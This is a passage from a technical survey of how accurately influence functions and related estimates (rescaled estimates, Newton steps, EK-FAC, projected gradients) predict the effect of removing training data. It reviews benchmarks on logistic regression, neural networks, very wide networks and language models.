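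Zou and colleagues call the influence function "notably less accurate" based on a Kendall's tau of 0.88, whereas Koh and colleagues described Spearman coefficients of 0.89 to 0.99 as surprisingly good. The results are more similar than these descriptions suggest, because Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's coefficient for the same data. If the estimates and true effects followed a joint normal distribution, a tau of 0.88 would correspond to a Spearman coefficient of about 0.98, near the top of Koh and colleagues' range. Both papers therefore report good rankings, and the two groups differ mainly in whether they consider the remaining errors acceptable.

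The simulation is also a favourable test of ranking, because Gaussian features keep the leverages more alike than real features often do.

### A benchmark on real data

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) compared influence functions, rescaled influence functions and Newton steps on six datasets with real features. Two of the datasets, the dog-or-fish images and the spam emails, come from the earlier work by Koh and colleagues.

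| Dataset | Task | $n$ | $d$ | $d/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 40,000 | 512 | 0.013 |
| Cat vs Dog | Images | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Truck vs Automobile | Images | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sound | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 |
| DogFish | Images | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 |

The spam features are word counts, and the features of the other datasets come from fixed neural networks. The ratio $d/n$ is only an upper bound on average leverage. DogFish has the highest ratio but also a fairly strong penalty. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, its penalty per example was 22 times as large as the one for spam. The four new datasets have a very weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.00001.

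Rubinstein and Hopkins removed groups of 0.1% to 5% of the training examples. They used random groups, clusters of examples close to each other in one feature or in all features, and groups drawn from the examples with the highest or lowest influence estimates. After each removal, they measured the self-loss and, on a set of test examples, the change in the total predicted probability of one class and in the total loss. The test set mixed random examples with ones the model predicted badly.

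They calculated each change by evaluating these quantities at the estimated parameters, so errors in the results come from the parameter estimates and not from a linear approximation of the loss. Using the linear approximation instead made little difference. This may be because their groups were much smaller than the largest ones in the 2019 experiments, so the predictions moved less.

Rubinstein and Hopkins used IMDB only for a separate test. On the other five datasets, the rescaled estimates were more accurate than the influence function for every outcome measure. The rescaled estimates were usually close to both the Newton step and the result of retraining, while the influence function typically underestimated the effects. The paper presents these results as scatter plots, which show the pattern clearly but do not give an average error for each dataset.

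### Changing the number of examples and the penalty

Datasets differ in their features and labels as well as in $d/n$. To isolate the effect of $d/n$, Rubinstein and Hopkins took random subsamples of the IMDB reviews, which reduced $n$ while keeping the task and the 512 features the same. When there were many more reviews than features, the influence function and the rescaled estimate gave similar values for self-loss. As the subsamples became smaller, the influence function increasingly underestimated self-loss, while the rescaled estimate remained much closer to the true value.

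The same percentages of data were removed from each subsample, so the growing error did not come from removing a larger share. This growth in error is the clearest evidence from real features that the influence function becomes less accurate as $d/n$ rises.

A second test on DogFish varied the strength of the penalty while $n$ and $d$ stayed fixed. The influence function was accurate only when the penalty was strong, while the rescaled estimate was accurate at every strength. The ratio $d/n$ can't explain why the influence function's accuracy changed, because it was 1.14 in every run. Average leverage falls as the penalty grows, so it can explain the change.

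The rescaled estimate also had visible errors on ESC-50 and on the smallest IMDB subsamples. Rubinstein and Hopkins mention these errors but don't trace their cause. The rescaled estimate adds up single-example Newton steps, so it can fail because the removed examples share curvature or because the Newton step itself is inaccurate.

Shared curvature could plausibly explain the ESC-50 results. The dataset has 40 recordings in each of 50 categories, such as cats or chainsaws, and about 32 of each are in the training data. The largest groups contain 80 recordings, so a cluster of similar sounds could include all the training recordings in a category. Removing that cluster would remove most of the information about that kind of sound, but the rescaled estimate calculates the effect of removing each recording as if the others were still in the training data.

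An inaccurate Newton step is more likely for the small IMDB subsamples. With few reviews, many features and almost no penalty, the model may separate the two classes nearly perfectly. The fitted probabilities are then close to 0 or 1, where the loss has little curvature. If a removal substantially shifts the scores of the remaining reviews, the curvature of the loss can change by a large factor, which a single Newton step does not account for. Measuring, for each dataset, how far the Newton step is from retraining would test both explanations.

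### Why the ranking fails on Cat vs Dog

Koh and colleagues left open why the influence function ranks groups of examples well but underestimates their effects. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that this happens if the correction factor $1/(1-h_i)$ is similar for most examples.

Groups can make the factors look more alike than they are. If all the members of a group push a prediction in the same direction, the correction for the group is a weighted average of its members' factors. Averages over 100 random examples vary much less than individual factors, so random groups can follow a straight line even if the leverages are quite uneven. A good ranking of large random groups is therefore weak evidence that single examples are ranked well.

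Groups selected in different ways may have different average leverages. A cluster of typical images may have low leverages, while a group of badly fitted or unusual images may have high ones. If so, the relation between estimated and actual effects differs by selection method, and a ranking that combines groups from different methods can be wrong even though the ranking within each method is right.

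On Cat vs Dog, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the relation between the influence estimates and the actual changes in test predictions varied greatly with how the groups were chosen. Across all groups, the relation wasn't monotone, so a larger estimate did not reliably mean a larger effect. The rescaled estimate remained accurate.

The rescaled estimate differs from the influence function only by a factor for each example, so uneven leverages are enough to explain the failure. The average leverage on this dataset is at most 0.21. If every image had that leverage, the influence function would capture 79% of each single-example effect and preserve their order. Truck vs Automobile has the same $n$, $d$, image network and penalty, but Rubinstein and Hopkins do not describe a comparable failure there, so the ratio $d/n$ alone probably doesn't determine whether a ranking is reliable.

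Uneven leverages can do more than swap two groups with similar effects. Imagine a group in which ten examples each have an influence estimate of $+1$ and a leverage of 0.1, while eight others each have an estimate of $-1$ and a leverage of 0.5. The influence function adds these up to $+2$. The rescaled estimate is

$$\frac{10}{0.9}-\frac{8}{0.5}\approx-4.9.$$

The influence function gives the wrong sign for the group even though it gives the right sign for every member. This can happen most easily when the members' effects nearly cancel. It can't happen when the effects all have the same sign, as nearly all do in a group chosen for its high positive influence.

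Koh and colleagues were right that influence functions often rank groups well, but a user cannot assume that they will do so on a new dataset. The ranking is doubtful when the leverages vary widely, for example when most are near 0.1 and some are near 0.9, even though their average may be low.

### Large random removals

The 2025 benchmark removed at most 5% of the data, which favours the rescaled estimate, whose error grows with the size of the removed group. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) tested larger random removals and added the doubly rescaled estimate, which also multiplies by $n/(n-k)$.

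One test used 65,536 simulated examples with 512 Gaussian features, and the other used the IMDB reviews. Both tests measured each method's error in the parameters, weighted by how much that error changed the scores of the training examples. The Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were much more accurate in both tests than the influence function and the ordinary rescaled estimate, especially when more examples were removed.

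The average leverage in the simulation is at most 0.008, so dividing by $1-h_i$ changes a typical estimate by less than 1%. But removing 10% of the examples at random raises the extra factor, which corrects for group size, to 1.11. The result supports this correction but provides almost no evidence about high-dimensional models. It also shows that a rescaled estimate can be nearly as inaccurate as the influence function when $d/n$ is low and the group is large.

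### What fixed features leave out

Fixed features make it possible to vary $d/n$ on the same task, as on IMDB, or to vary leverage at the same $d/n$, as on DogFish. The comparison is also reliable because Rubinstein and Hopkins trained the logistic regression until it had essentially reached its minimum, so the measured effects did not depend on where training started. In this setting, there is strong evidence that the influence function's underestimate grows with leverage.

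However, $d$ counts only the parameters of the final classifier. The network that produces the image features has millions of parameters, but removing an image doesn't change it in these experiments. If a developer had trained the whole network on the 9,600 cat and dog images, removing some of them could also change the features of the others. An image's leverage in the final classifier doesn't measure that effect.

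The same problem arises in a simpler form in one of the 2019 experiments. Koh and colleagues used the training data to select 328 language features for the chemical and disease task, and kept this selection fixed whenever they removed a group. They acknowledge that removing data could in general change the selection. Their "actual effect" is therefore the effect of refitting the classifier without reselecting the features.

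These experiments also can't show how accurate influence functions are at the ratios of parameters to training examples typical of deep networks. The highest ratio was 2 in the simulation and 1.14 on real data, whereas a network can have thousands of parameters per training example. One can't simply extend the IMDB trend to such ratios, because one can't determine a network's leverages from its number of parameters, and a network may not have a single minimum that retraining returns to.

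## Experiments with neural networks that can be retrained

Influence estimates often disagree with retraining when a developer trains a whole network instead of only its last layer. High leverage can cause part of the disagreement, as can unfinished training, random variation between training runs, and a loss with many minima. Researchers have tried to separate these causes in networks small enough to retrain. Their results suggest that leverage matters a lot in very wide networks with a weak penalty, but probably isn't the main reason influence functions rank examples badly in ordinary ones.

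### Width, depth and weight decay

The first broad test gave discouraging results. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) started with the Iris dataset, measurements of 150 flowers, because a network trained on it is so small that they could compute its exact Hessian. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, then removed one training flower at a time and continued training from the existing parameters for 7,500 steps. They compared the estimated and actual effects of these removals on the test flower with the highest loss, using the most influential 16.6% of the training flowers.

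Spearman's coefficient fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network's width grew from 8 to 50 units. With one hidden layer, the number of parameters rises from 67 to 403, from fewer than the number of flowers to more than twice as many. This suggests that $d/n$ matters, but the comparison covers at most 25 flowers and a single test flower. Treating the 25 as a random sample gives overlapping 95% intervals of about 0.62 to 0.92 for the narrow network and 0.20 to 0.79 for the wide one. The steady decline across the intermediate widths makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show which consequence of the extra width caused the decline.

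Weight decay, which is a ridge penalty on a network's weights, made a larger difference. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the coefficient was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without. Weight decay lowers leverage without changing the number of parameters, so this result fits an explanation based on leverage. However, the Hessian had no inverse without weight decay, and Basu and colleagues had to add damping of 0.001, so the two estimates were also computed differently.

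Accuracy also fell with depth, and the error in the estimated parameter changes was especially large beyond five layers. Basu and colleagues link this to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which rose as they added layers. In one experiment, increasing the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered this curvature and raised the coefficient from 0.47 to 0.72. However, leverage depends on how much of the curvature a single example supplies, which the largest eigenvalue does not measure. For example, multiplying the loss and the penalty by ten makes every eigenvalue ten times as large but leaves every leverage unchanged.

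Basu and colleagues then moved to image classifiers, for which they could only approximate the inverse Hessian. They used MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and compared estimated and actual effects for the 40 most influential training images. The table lists Spearman's coefficient for each network, roughly from shallowest to deepest.

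| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The MNIST columns fit the idea that more parameters and less regularisation make the estimates worse. The small CNN has 2,600 parameters, LeNet has 44,000 and ResNet50 has over 20 million. But depth, architecture and the number of parameters change together, so the table can't show which of them matters.

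The CIFAR-10 columns fit less well. Three of the five networks had a higher coefficient without weight decay than with it, although with 40 images per comparison some of these differences could be due to chance. Most of the coefficients were also higher than on MNIST. Basu and colleagues suggest that the networks are less over-parameterised on CIFAR-10. This cannot be true if over-parameterisation means a high $d/n$, because CIFAR-10 has fewer training images than MNIST. The networks may have less spare capacity on CIFAR-10 because photographs are harder to classify than digits, but spare capacity in this sense depends on how closely the model fits the data, which $d/n$ doesn't measure.

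The choice of examples also affected the coefficient. For the small CNN trained on a tenth of MNIST, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It was much lower when Basu and colleagues measured it on 100 training images around the 30th percentile of influence instead of the 100 most influential. Images around the 30th percentile have small, similar effects, so small errors can change their order.

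### Noise in the retrained models

A poor correlation can also come from the retrained models, because the measured effect of removal includes every other difference between two training runs. Basu and colleagues saw this most clearly on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images and a network of 25.5 million parameters. They removed 50 images one at a time and continued training for two epochs, or passes through the data. The correlation between the measured effects and the influence estimates was below 0.15 for both test images.

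As a check, they also continued training for two epochs without removing any images. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one of 1.2 million images is unlikely to change a loss by as much as 0.679. The network had not finished training, so the comparison with the original model mainly measured the extra training.

Extra training lowers the correlation only when it changes the loss by different amounts across the 50 runs, for example because each run sees the images in a different order. Basu and colleagues observed high variability between retrained models and concluded that removing single images may not reliably measure their true effects at this scale.

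This kind of noise limits the correlation that even a perfect estimate can reach. Suppose the standard deviation of the random variation between runs is three times that of the true effects. A perfect estimate would have a Pearson correlation of only 0.32 with the results of one run per example. Averaging 10 runs per example would raise the limit to 0.73, and averaging 100 would raise it to 0.96. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the results from two independent sets of retrained models correlate.

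Random initialisation was less of a problem in the small networks, as the correlations for the small CNN and LeNet on MNIST varied little between starting points. These tests changed only the initial parameters or the optimiser, so the order of the training data and the length of training may still matter.

### Five parts of the gap

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tried to find out where the disagreement comes from. They trained a series of models that lead step by step from full retraining to the influence estimate, changing one thing at a time. The distance between two neighbouring models measures one part of the gap:

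1. The *warm-start gap* is the difference between retraining without the example from the original random initialisation and retraining from the already trained parameters. With a convex loss and a penalty, both reach the same minimum. A network can end up at different ones.
2. The *proximity gap* comes from damping. Adding a constant to the Hessian has the same effect as penalising any movement away from the trained parameters, so a damped estimate describes a model that is held close to its starting point.
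3. The *non-convergence gap* comes from unfinished training. If the trained parameters are not at a minimum, further training moves them even when nobody removes an example.
4. The *linearisation error* comes from replacing the remaining problem with a first-order approximation.
5. The *solver error* comes from computing the product with the inverse Hessian only approximately.

Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples from each dataset in turn. When they retrained from the beginning, they reused the original initialisation and, for as long as the original training had lasted, the same order of the data, which limits random variation between runs. They measured each part by how far the network's outputs moved, on average over the training set. A selection of the results:

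| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Network with two hidden layers, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

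The first three parts were much larger than the last two in every network. Bae and colleagues call these three parts gaps instead of errors because they separate different questions. Retraining from the beginning shows what a model would have learned without an example. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what the example contributes to the current model and has no interest in the effect of longer training.

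Basu and colleagues found that retraining from the beginning and retraining from the trained parameters gave similar correlations. Bae and colleagues found that the two often gave very different results in their networks. The papers used different networks and training schedules, and neither isolated the reason for the disagreement.

Bae and colleagues measured how the five parts changed as they varied one setting at a time in a network with two hidden layers, trained on a tenth of MNIST. More training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the last two parts but increased the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the data increased the warm-start gap and sharply increased the linearisation error.

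They also varied the width from 16 to 8,192 units per layer. The only change they report as width increased is a fall in the linearisation error, which fits earlier findings that wide networks behave more like linear models. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth.

These results don't contradict the decline on Iris. At a width of 16, the network has about 13,000 parameters, or two for each of the roughly 6,000 training images, and at a width of 8,192 it has about 12,000 per image. The experiment therefore begins near the ratio of parameters to examples where the Iris experiment ends. It also measures distances between outputs, whereas Basu and colleagues measured how well the estimates ranked the examples.

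### The question that damped influence functions answer

Bae and colleagues define a new target that leaves out the first three parts, called the *proximal Bregman response function*. It is the model that results from removing an example's loss while keeping the other predictions, and the parameters, close to those of the trained model. Write $\hat\theta$ for the trained parameters, whether or not training has finished, and $\mu$ for the damping. The target is

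$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n D_j(\theta)-\frac1n\,\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2 .$$

$D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new prediction for example $j$ is from the trained model's prediction. When the loss is half the squared error, $D_j$ is half the squared difference between the two predictions. For the usual classification loss, minimising $D_j$ is equivalent to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the original labels. The trained model therefore already minimises the first term, so continued training changes the model only because the loss of example $i$ is subtracted.

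Influence functions approximated this target far better than they approximated retraining. For the two-hidden-layer network on MNIST, Spearman's coefficient between estimated and actual changes in test loss was 0.01 for retraining from the beginning, 0.35 for retraining from the trained parameters and 0.99 for the new target. For ResNet-20, the coefficients were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. With only 20 removed examples, a coefficient between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relationship, so the exact values for retraining mean little, but those for the new target are clearly higher.

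Bae and colleagues also made a harder comparison than Basu and colleagues, because they removed random examples, most of which probably have little effect. Basu and colleagues mostly removed the examples with the highest estimated influence. This choice of examples could partly explain why their results for similar networks differ.

Bae and colleagues also measured how much unfinished training contributes. They continued training twice from the same parameters, once with all the data and once without the example. They then added the difference between the two resulting sets of parameters to the original model's parameters, which cancels most of the effect of longer training. They tried this on two regression and two image datasets, using influence estimates computed with the full Hessian.

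| Dataset | Ordinary warm-start retraining | Difference between two runs | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | −0.14 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

The coefficients rose on all four datasets, even though $n$, $d$ and the influence estimates stayed the same. So a substantial part of the apparent error came from how the true effect was measured.

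### Where leverage enters the decomposition

The small linearisation errors might seem to rule out leverage as a cause. In a linear model, the linearisation error is exactly where the factor $1-h_i$ appears. With half the squared error, the divergence for example $i$ adds the curvature that subtracting its loss takes away. What remains is the curvature of the other examples plus the damping, so the new target is the damped Newton step. The influence estimate keeps the curvature of example $i$, and the two differ by one minus the damped leverage. (This follows from the formulas; Bae and colleagues do not discuss leverage.)

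However, their experiments could report a linearisation error close to zero even if the undamped leverage were high. One reason is that damping lowers the leverage. They average the loss over the examples, so damping of 0.001 with 6,000 images adds as much curvature in every direction as 6 examples that each supply a curvature of 1. If one such example lies in a direction that no other example constrains, its leverage is 1 without damping and $1/7$ with it. The decomposition then counts most of the missing effect in the proximity gap, because damping changes the retraining problem that the influence function approximates.

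Averaging the output distance over the training set can also hide the error. High leverage mostly affects an example's own prediction. If the influence function were off by 1 on that prediction and exact on the other 5,999, the average distance would be 0.0002, which rounds to 0.000 in the table. The high correlations with the new target don't show that the estimates are accurate either, since estimates can be far too small and still rank the examples correctly.

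In a model that fits every training point, the missing effect can appear as a warm-start gap. For example, linear regression with orthonormal features and no penalty, trained from zero, predicts every label exactly. Retraining from zero without an example whose label is 1 lowers the prediction for that example from 1 to 0. Retraining from the fitted parameters changes nothing, because the model still fits all the remaining labels. The influence estimate and the new target are also zero, as expected at interpolation. The decomposition therefore assigns the whole error to the warm start and none to linearisation.

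Bae and colleagues note that a network with more parameters than examples can have many minima, and that which one it reaches depends on where training starts. A large warm-start gap may itself result from having more parameters than the data can determine, so one can't treat high dimension and the warm-start gap as competing explanations.

### Very wide networks

Kernel regression makes it possible to study networks with many parameters without these complications. As a network's width approaches infinity, its parameters move so little in training that its features stay almost fixed. With suitable scaling, training the network is then equivalent to kernel ridge regression with a known similarity function, the neural tangent kernel. *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) uses this equivalence to calculate the effect of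 removing an example from a wide network.

Their network has one hidden layer and a single output. They trained only the first layer of weights, with squared loss and a penalty on the distance from the initial weights. They removed the example from the kernel regression exactly, using a formula similar to Sherman–Morrison, instead of using the influence function. They compared the result with retraining on 5,000 images from two classes, either two digits in MNIST or cars and planes in CIFAR-10.

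| Hidden units | MNIST, Spearman | CIFAR-10, Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.934 | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.953 | 0.867 |
| 40,000 | 0.957 | 0.915 |
| 80,000 | 0.973 | 0.961 |

The agreement improved as the number of parameters rose. On MNIST, these networks have about 1,600 to 12,500 trainable parameters per image, while the two-hidden-layer network for which Bae and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.01 has only about 300. So a high $d/n$ doesn't by itself make removal effects unpredictable. However, the comparison is not a fair test of influence functions, because Zhang and Zhang used a different estimator and a network designed to behave almost linearly.

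Their proof that the kernel calculation matches the network requires a width of at least order $n^6$, even with the largest penalty it allows. Ignoring constants, that is about $1.6\times10^{22}$ hidden units for 5,000 images. The evidence that 10,000 to 80,000 units are enough therefore comes from the measured correlations, not the theorem.

For the ordinary influence function, Zhang and Zhang's analysis gives much worse results. They trace the influence function's error mainly to the gap between an example's training residual and its leave-one-out residual. This is the factor $1-h_i$ from ridge regression, although they do not call it leverage. Let $\kappa_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training data and $\lambda$ the penalty. Then

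$$1-h_i=\lambda\,\big[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{ii}\le\frac{\lambda}{\kappa_{\min}+\lambda}.$$

The influence function therefore misses at least a share $\kappa_{\min}/(\kappa_{\min}+\lambda)$ of every effect, ignoring a usually small term for the curvature of the test loss. This share is at least half when the penalty $\lambda$ equals the smallest eigenvalue $\kappa_{\min}$, and at least 91% when the penalty is a tenth of that eigenvalue. Zhang and Zhang varied the penalty from 1/16 to 16 on both image sets and found that this lower bound tracked the actual error well.

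The error was also larger for training images that had few similar images in the data. This is what one would expect from leverage, and it means that an influence function could rank unusual images too low.

Very wide networks thus provide the strongest evidence that leverage causes errors in neural networks, because they avoid the other problems. The penalty gives the kernel regression a single minimum, the small initial weights limit the effect of the random seed, and Zhang and Zhang trained for 5,000 epochs so that the loss converged. But the hidden features hardly change during training, which makes the model similar to the logistic regressions on frozen features. We therefore can't use it to determine how much of the error in an ordinary network comes from changes in the features.

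### How far each cause can explain poor rankings

Leverage explains why influence functions underestimate effects better than it explains why they fail to rank them at all. In simulated logistic regression, Kendall's tau was still 0.88 with an average leverage of about 0.69. For a rank correlation to fall to 0.1 or below, leverage would have to vary enormously between examples, or the estimates would have to be so small that other errors determined their order. Both are possible in a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, but none of these studies measured leverage in such a network.

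Unfinished training has better direct support as a cause of poor rankings, because subtracting its effect raised the coefficients on all four datasets. The role of non-convexity is harder to assess, because the large warm-start gaps could come from training runs that end in different minima, from continued training that drifts along a flat region, or from interpolation in a nearly linear model. Variation between runs clearly affected the ImageNet comparison. It is less likely to explain the results of Bae and colleagues, who kept the initialisation and data order fixed, although training can amplify even the small effect of removing one example.

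A more recent approach measures how stable the scores are, which avoids some of the computation needed for retraining. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculated how far scores from TRAK, which linearises the network, could move if the training data changed slightly. They could guarantee the order of 68.7% of the pairs they considered when they measured changes relative to the spread of the features, and 0% when they used ordinary distances. A stable ranking can still be wrong, so these percentages don't measure accuracy. Li, Li and Chen also trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, with 5,130 parameters for 50,000 images, or about 0.1 parameters per image.

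Li and colleagues retrained a small network on MNIST as a separate check. Removing the images with the highest scores raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random images, so the scores contain useful information about which images matter. But a fairly rough ranking could pass the same test, and the test doesn't show whether the scores underestimate the effects.

### A design that would isolate $d/n$

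To test how dimension affects the accuracy of influence functions, researchers would need networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The networks would also need a smooth activation function and enough weight decay that the loss has positive curvature in every direction at the trained parameters. Researchers would train them until the gradient was close to zero. They could then vary both the width and the number of training examples, so that some pairs of networks had the same ratio of parameters to examples, $d/n$, but different sizes. If the ratio determines the error, those pairs should have similar errors. Researchers couldn't test this by varying only the width, because widening a network also changes which features it learns.

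For each removed example, training would continue both with and without it, from the same parameters and with the same data order. The difference between the two results would be the true effect of removing the example. Repeating this over many seeds would show how well two independent sets of true effects agree, and therefore how high a correlation an estimate could reach. The removed examples should include random ones as well as the most influential, and the comparison should cover many test examples.

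Comparing the influence function with the Newton step would then separate leverage from other causes of error. If the influence estimates are wrong because they ignore the curvature lost when an example is removed, they should be too small, and the Newton step should be close to retraining. If both estimates are off by similar amounts, the error must have another cause, such as curvature that changes as the parameters move or a jump to another minimum. Varying the weight decay at a fixed $d/n$ would be a further test, as it was for logistic regression on the dog and fish images. The results should include the sizes of the effects as well as their ranking.

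## Evidence from large language models

Nobody can retrain a large language model once for each training example, leaving that example out. The models in *Under the Influence*, an evaluation by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, are very small by current standards, yet the largest was trained on 146 million sentences. Researchers therefore compare influence estimates with substitutes for the leave-one-out effect, such as another estimate, the effect of removing a large group of examples, or the results of retraining a much smaller network. These comparisons have exposed several faults in the estimates, but they reveal little about the underestimate that leverage causes, because most of them assess only how well the estimates rank the examples.

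### What counts as one example

A language model learns to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its training loss is a sum over tokens. One can group the terms of that sum into sentences, sequences or documents without changing the trained model, but the grouping changes $n$. The largest model of Sindlinger and colleagues has 355.8 million parameters, which gives these ratios:

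| Unit | Number of units $n$ | $d/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 5.66 billion | 0.063 |
| Sentence | 146.4 million | 2.4 |
| Full sequence of 512 tokens | 11.1 million | 32 |
| Document | at most 1.38 million | at least 258 |

The sequence row is hypothetical, because Sindlinger and colleagues split their text into sentences instead of packing it into full sequences. The document count includes text they held back from training, so the true ratio may be somewhat higher.

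The right unit for counting training examples is whatever someone wants to remove. If a publisher withdraws an article, $n$ is the number of documents. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, counts sentences. Removing a single token has to mean dropping its loss term, because deleting it from the text would also change the input to later predictions.

Influence estimates for documents can still be useful at a ratio of 258. A document's curvature is the sum of its tokens' curvatures, so the leverages add up to the same total, at most $d$, whether the units are tokens, sentences or documents. A larger unit has a larger share of that total, but the share is spread over more directions. For example, suppose that each token in a sentence of 39 tokens, the average length in this corpus, adds curvature in one direction and supplies 6.3% of the curvature there.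 If the 39 directions are unrelated, the influence function still captures about 94% of the effect of removing the sentence, even though $d/n$ for sentences is 2.4. If the directions overlap, the sentence supplies a larger share of the curvature in them, and the influence function captures less of the effect.

Repeated text also makes $n$ misleading. Sindlinger and colleagues removed 52% of their 341 million sentences by deleting exact repeats. Each repeat would have raised $n$ without constraining the model in a new direction.

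### Kronecker-factored Hessians and damping

The full Hessian of this model would have more than $10^{17}$ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to avoid forming such a matrix for models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, ignores interactions between layers and approximates one block for each weight matrix.

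For a weight matrix with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the block has 4.2 million rows and columns. One token's gradient for this matrix is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The simpler method K-FAC treats these two vectors as statistically independent, so it can replace the block with a Kronecker product of two small matrices, of sizes 1,024 and 4,096, which together hold about 18 million numbers instead of 18 trillion. EK-FAC also re-estimates the eigenvalues of the product in an extra pass over the data.

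This approximation can distort leverage. Without damping, the leverages from an EK-FAC block add up to the number of parameters in the block, however little data there is. If each token adds curvature in one direction, the true leverages can't add up to more than the number of tokens. With fewer tokens than parameters in the block, the average EK-FAC leverage would exceed 1, and dividing by $1-h_i$ would reverse the sign of a typical estimate. The model above has more than a thousand tokens for every parameter in such a block, so it is far from that point.

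Damping changes the effective dimension more. Grosse and colleagues add a tenth of a layer's average eigenvalue to its curvature in every direction. This limits the layer's effective dimension to 91% of its parameter count, a limit it reaches only when the curvature is equal in all directions. If 1% of the directions hold 99% of the curvature, the effective dimension falls to about 10% of the parameter count. Damping doesn't change the network's own leverages, so a low effective dimension after damping doesn't show that an undamped influence function would be accurate.

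Grosse and colleagues tested their influence estimates by correlating them with the proximal Bregman response function, which keeps the model close to its trained state. This function already includes damping, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect of retraining is lost to damping.

### Projected gradients

Storing a full gradient for each of millions of sentences would take too much space, so many methods compress the gradients with random projections. Sindlinger and colleagues reduce the gradient of each weight matrix to 64 × 64 numbers. With four weight matrices in each of the model's 24 layers, that leaves 393,216 numbers out of about 300 million.

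The effect on leverage depends on when the gradients are projected. TrackStar, one of the methods they test, projects the gradients first and then estimates the curvature from the projected gradients. As with TRAK, this caps the average leverage. The cap is about 0.08 here because they estimated the curvature from 5 million sentences. Their version of K-FAC instead corrects each gradient for curvature as part of the projection. Random projections roughly preserve lengths, so the leverage stays close to the K-FAC estimate.

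*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) derives how many projected dimensions are enough to preserve the scores. Without regularisation, the number has to grow with the rank of the curvature matrix $F$. With a constant $\lambda$ added to the curvature, it depends instead on

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(F(F+\lambda I)^{-1}\big),$$

which is the formula for effective degrees of freedom under a ridge penalty. Heavier damping therefore permits a smaller projection, because it has already suppressed the directions that the projection would lose. The theorem concerns agreement between projected and unprojected scores. Both can be far from the effect of retraining.

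### Normalised scores

Many language-model studies also divide each score by the length of the training example's gradient, usually after correcting the gradient for curvature. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* does this so that sentences with large gradients don't dominate the results. Sindlinger and colleagues divide by the length of the test sentence's gradient as well, so their score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

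Normalisation removes any error that only rescales an example's gradient. When an example adds curvature in one direction, the leverage correction multiplies its estimate by $1/(1-h_i)$, and normalisation cancels this factor. Hu and colleagues showed that omitting it can make the influence function rank the wrong example first, but the omission can't change a ranking of normalised scores. Normalisation also cancels the residual, so the scores don't collapse as the model approaches a perfect fit, unless a gradient becomes exactly zero.

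However, a normalised score no longer estimates the effect of removing a training example. Two sentences whose gradients point the same way get the same score, even if removing one would change the model a hundred times as much as removing the other. Normalisation also removes only part of the leverage error for a text with many tokens, because the leverage correction can change the direction of that text's gradient.

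When Sindlinger and colleagues searched for the sentences behind a model's factual knowledge, 22% of the top results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

### A controlled test on filtered training data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find the training sentences from which a model learned a particular property. They trained one model on all the data and another on the same data without the sentences that contain the property. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each item, they scored up to about 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten contained the property.

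They studied four points of English grammar, using pairs of test sentences of which one is correct:

- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself"
- Polarity items: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore"
- Quantifiers after *there*: "There are few cars", not "There are all cars"
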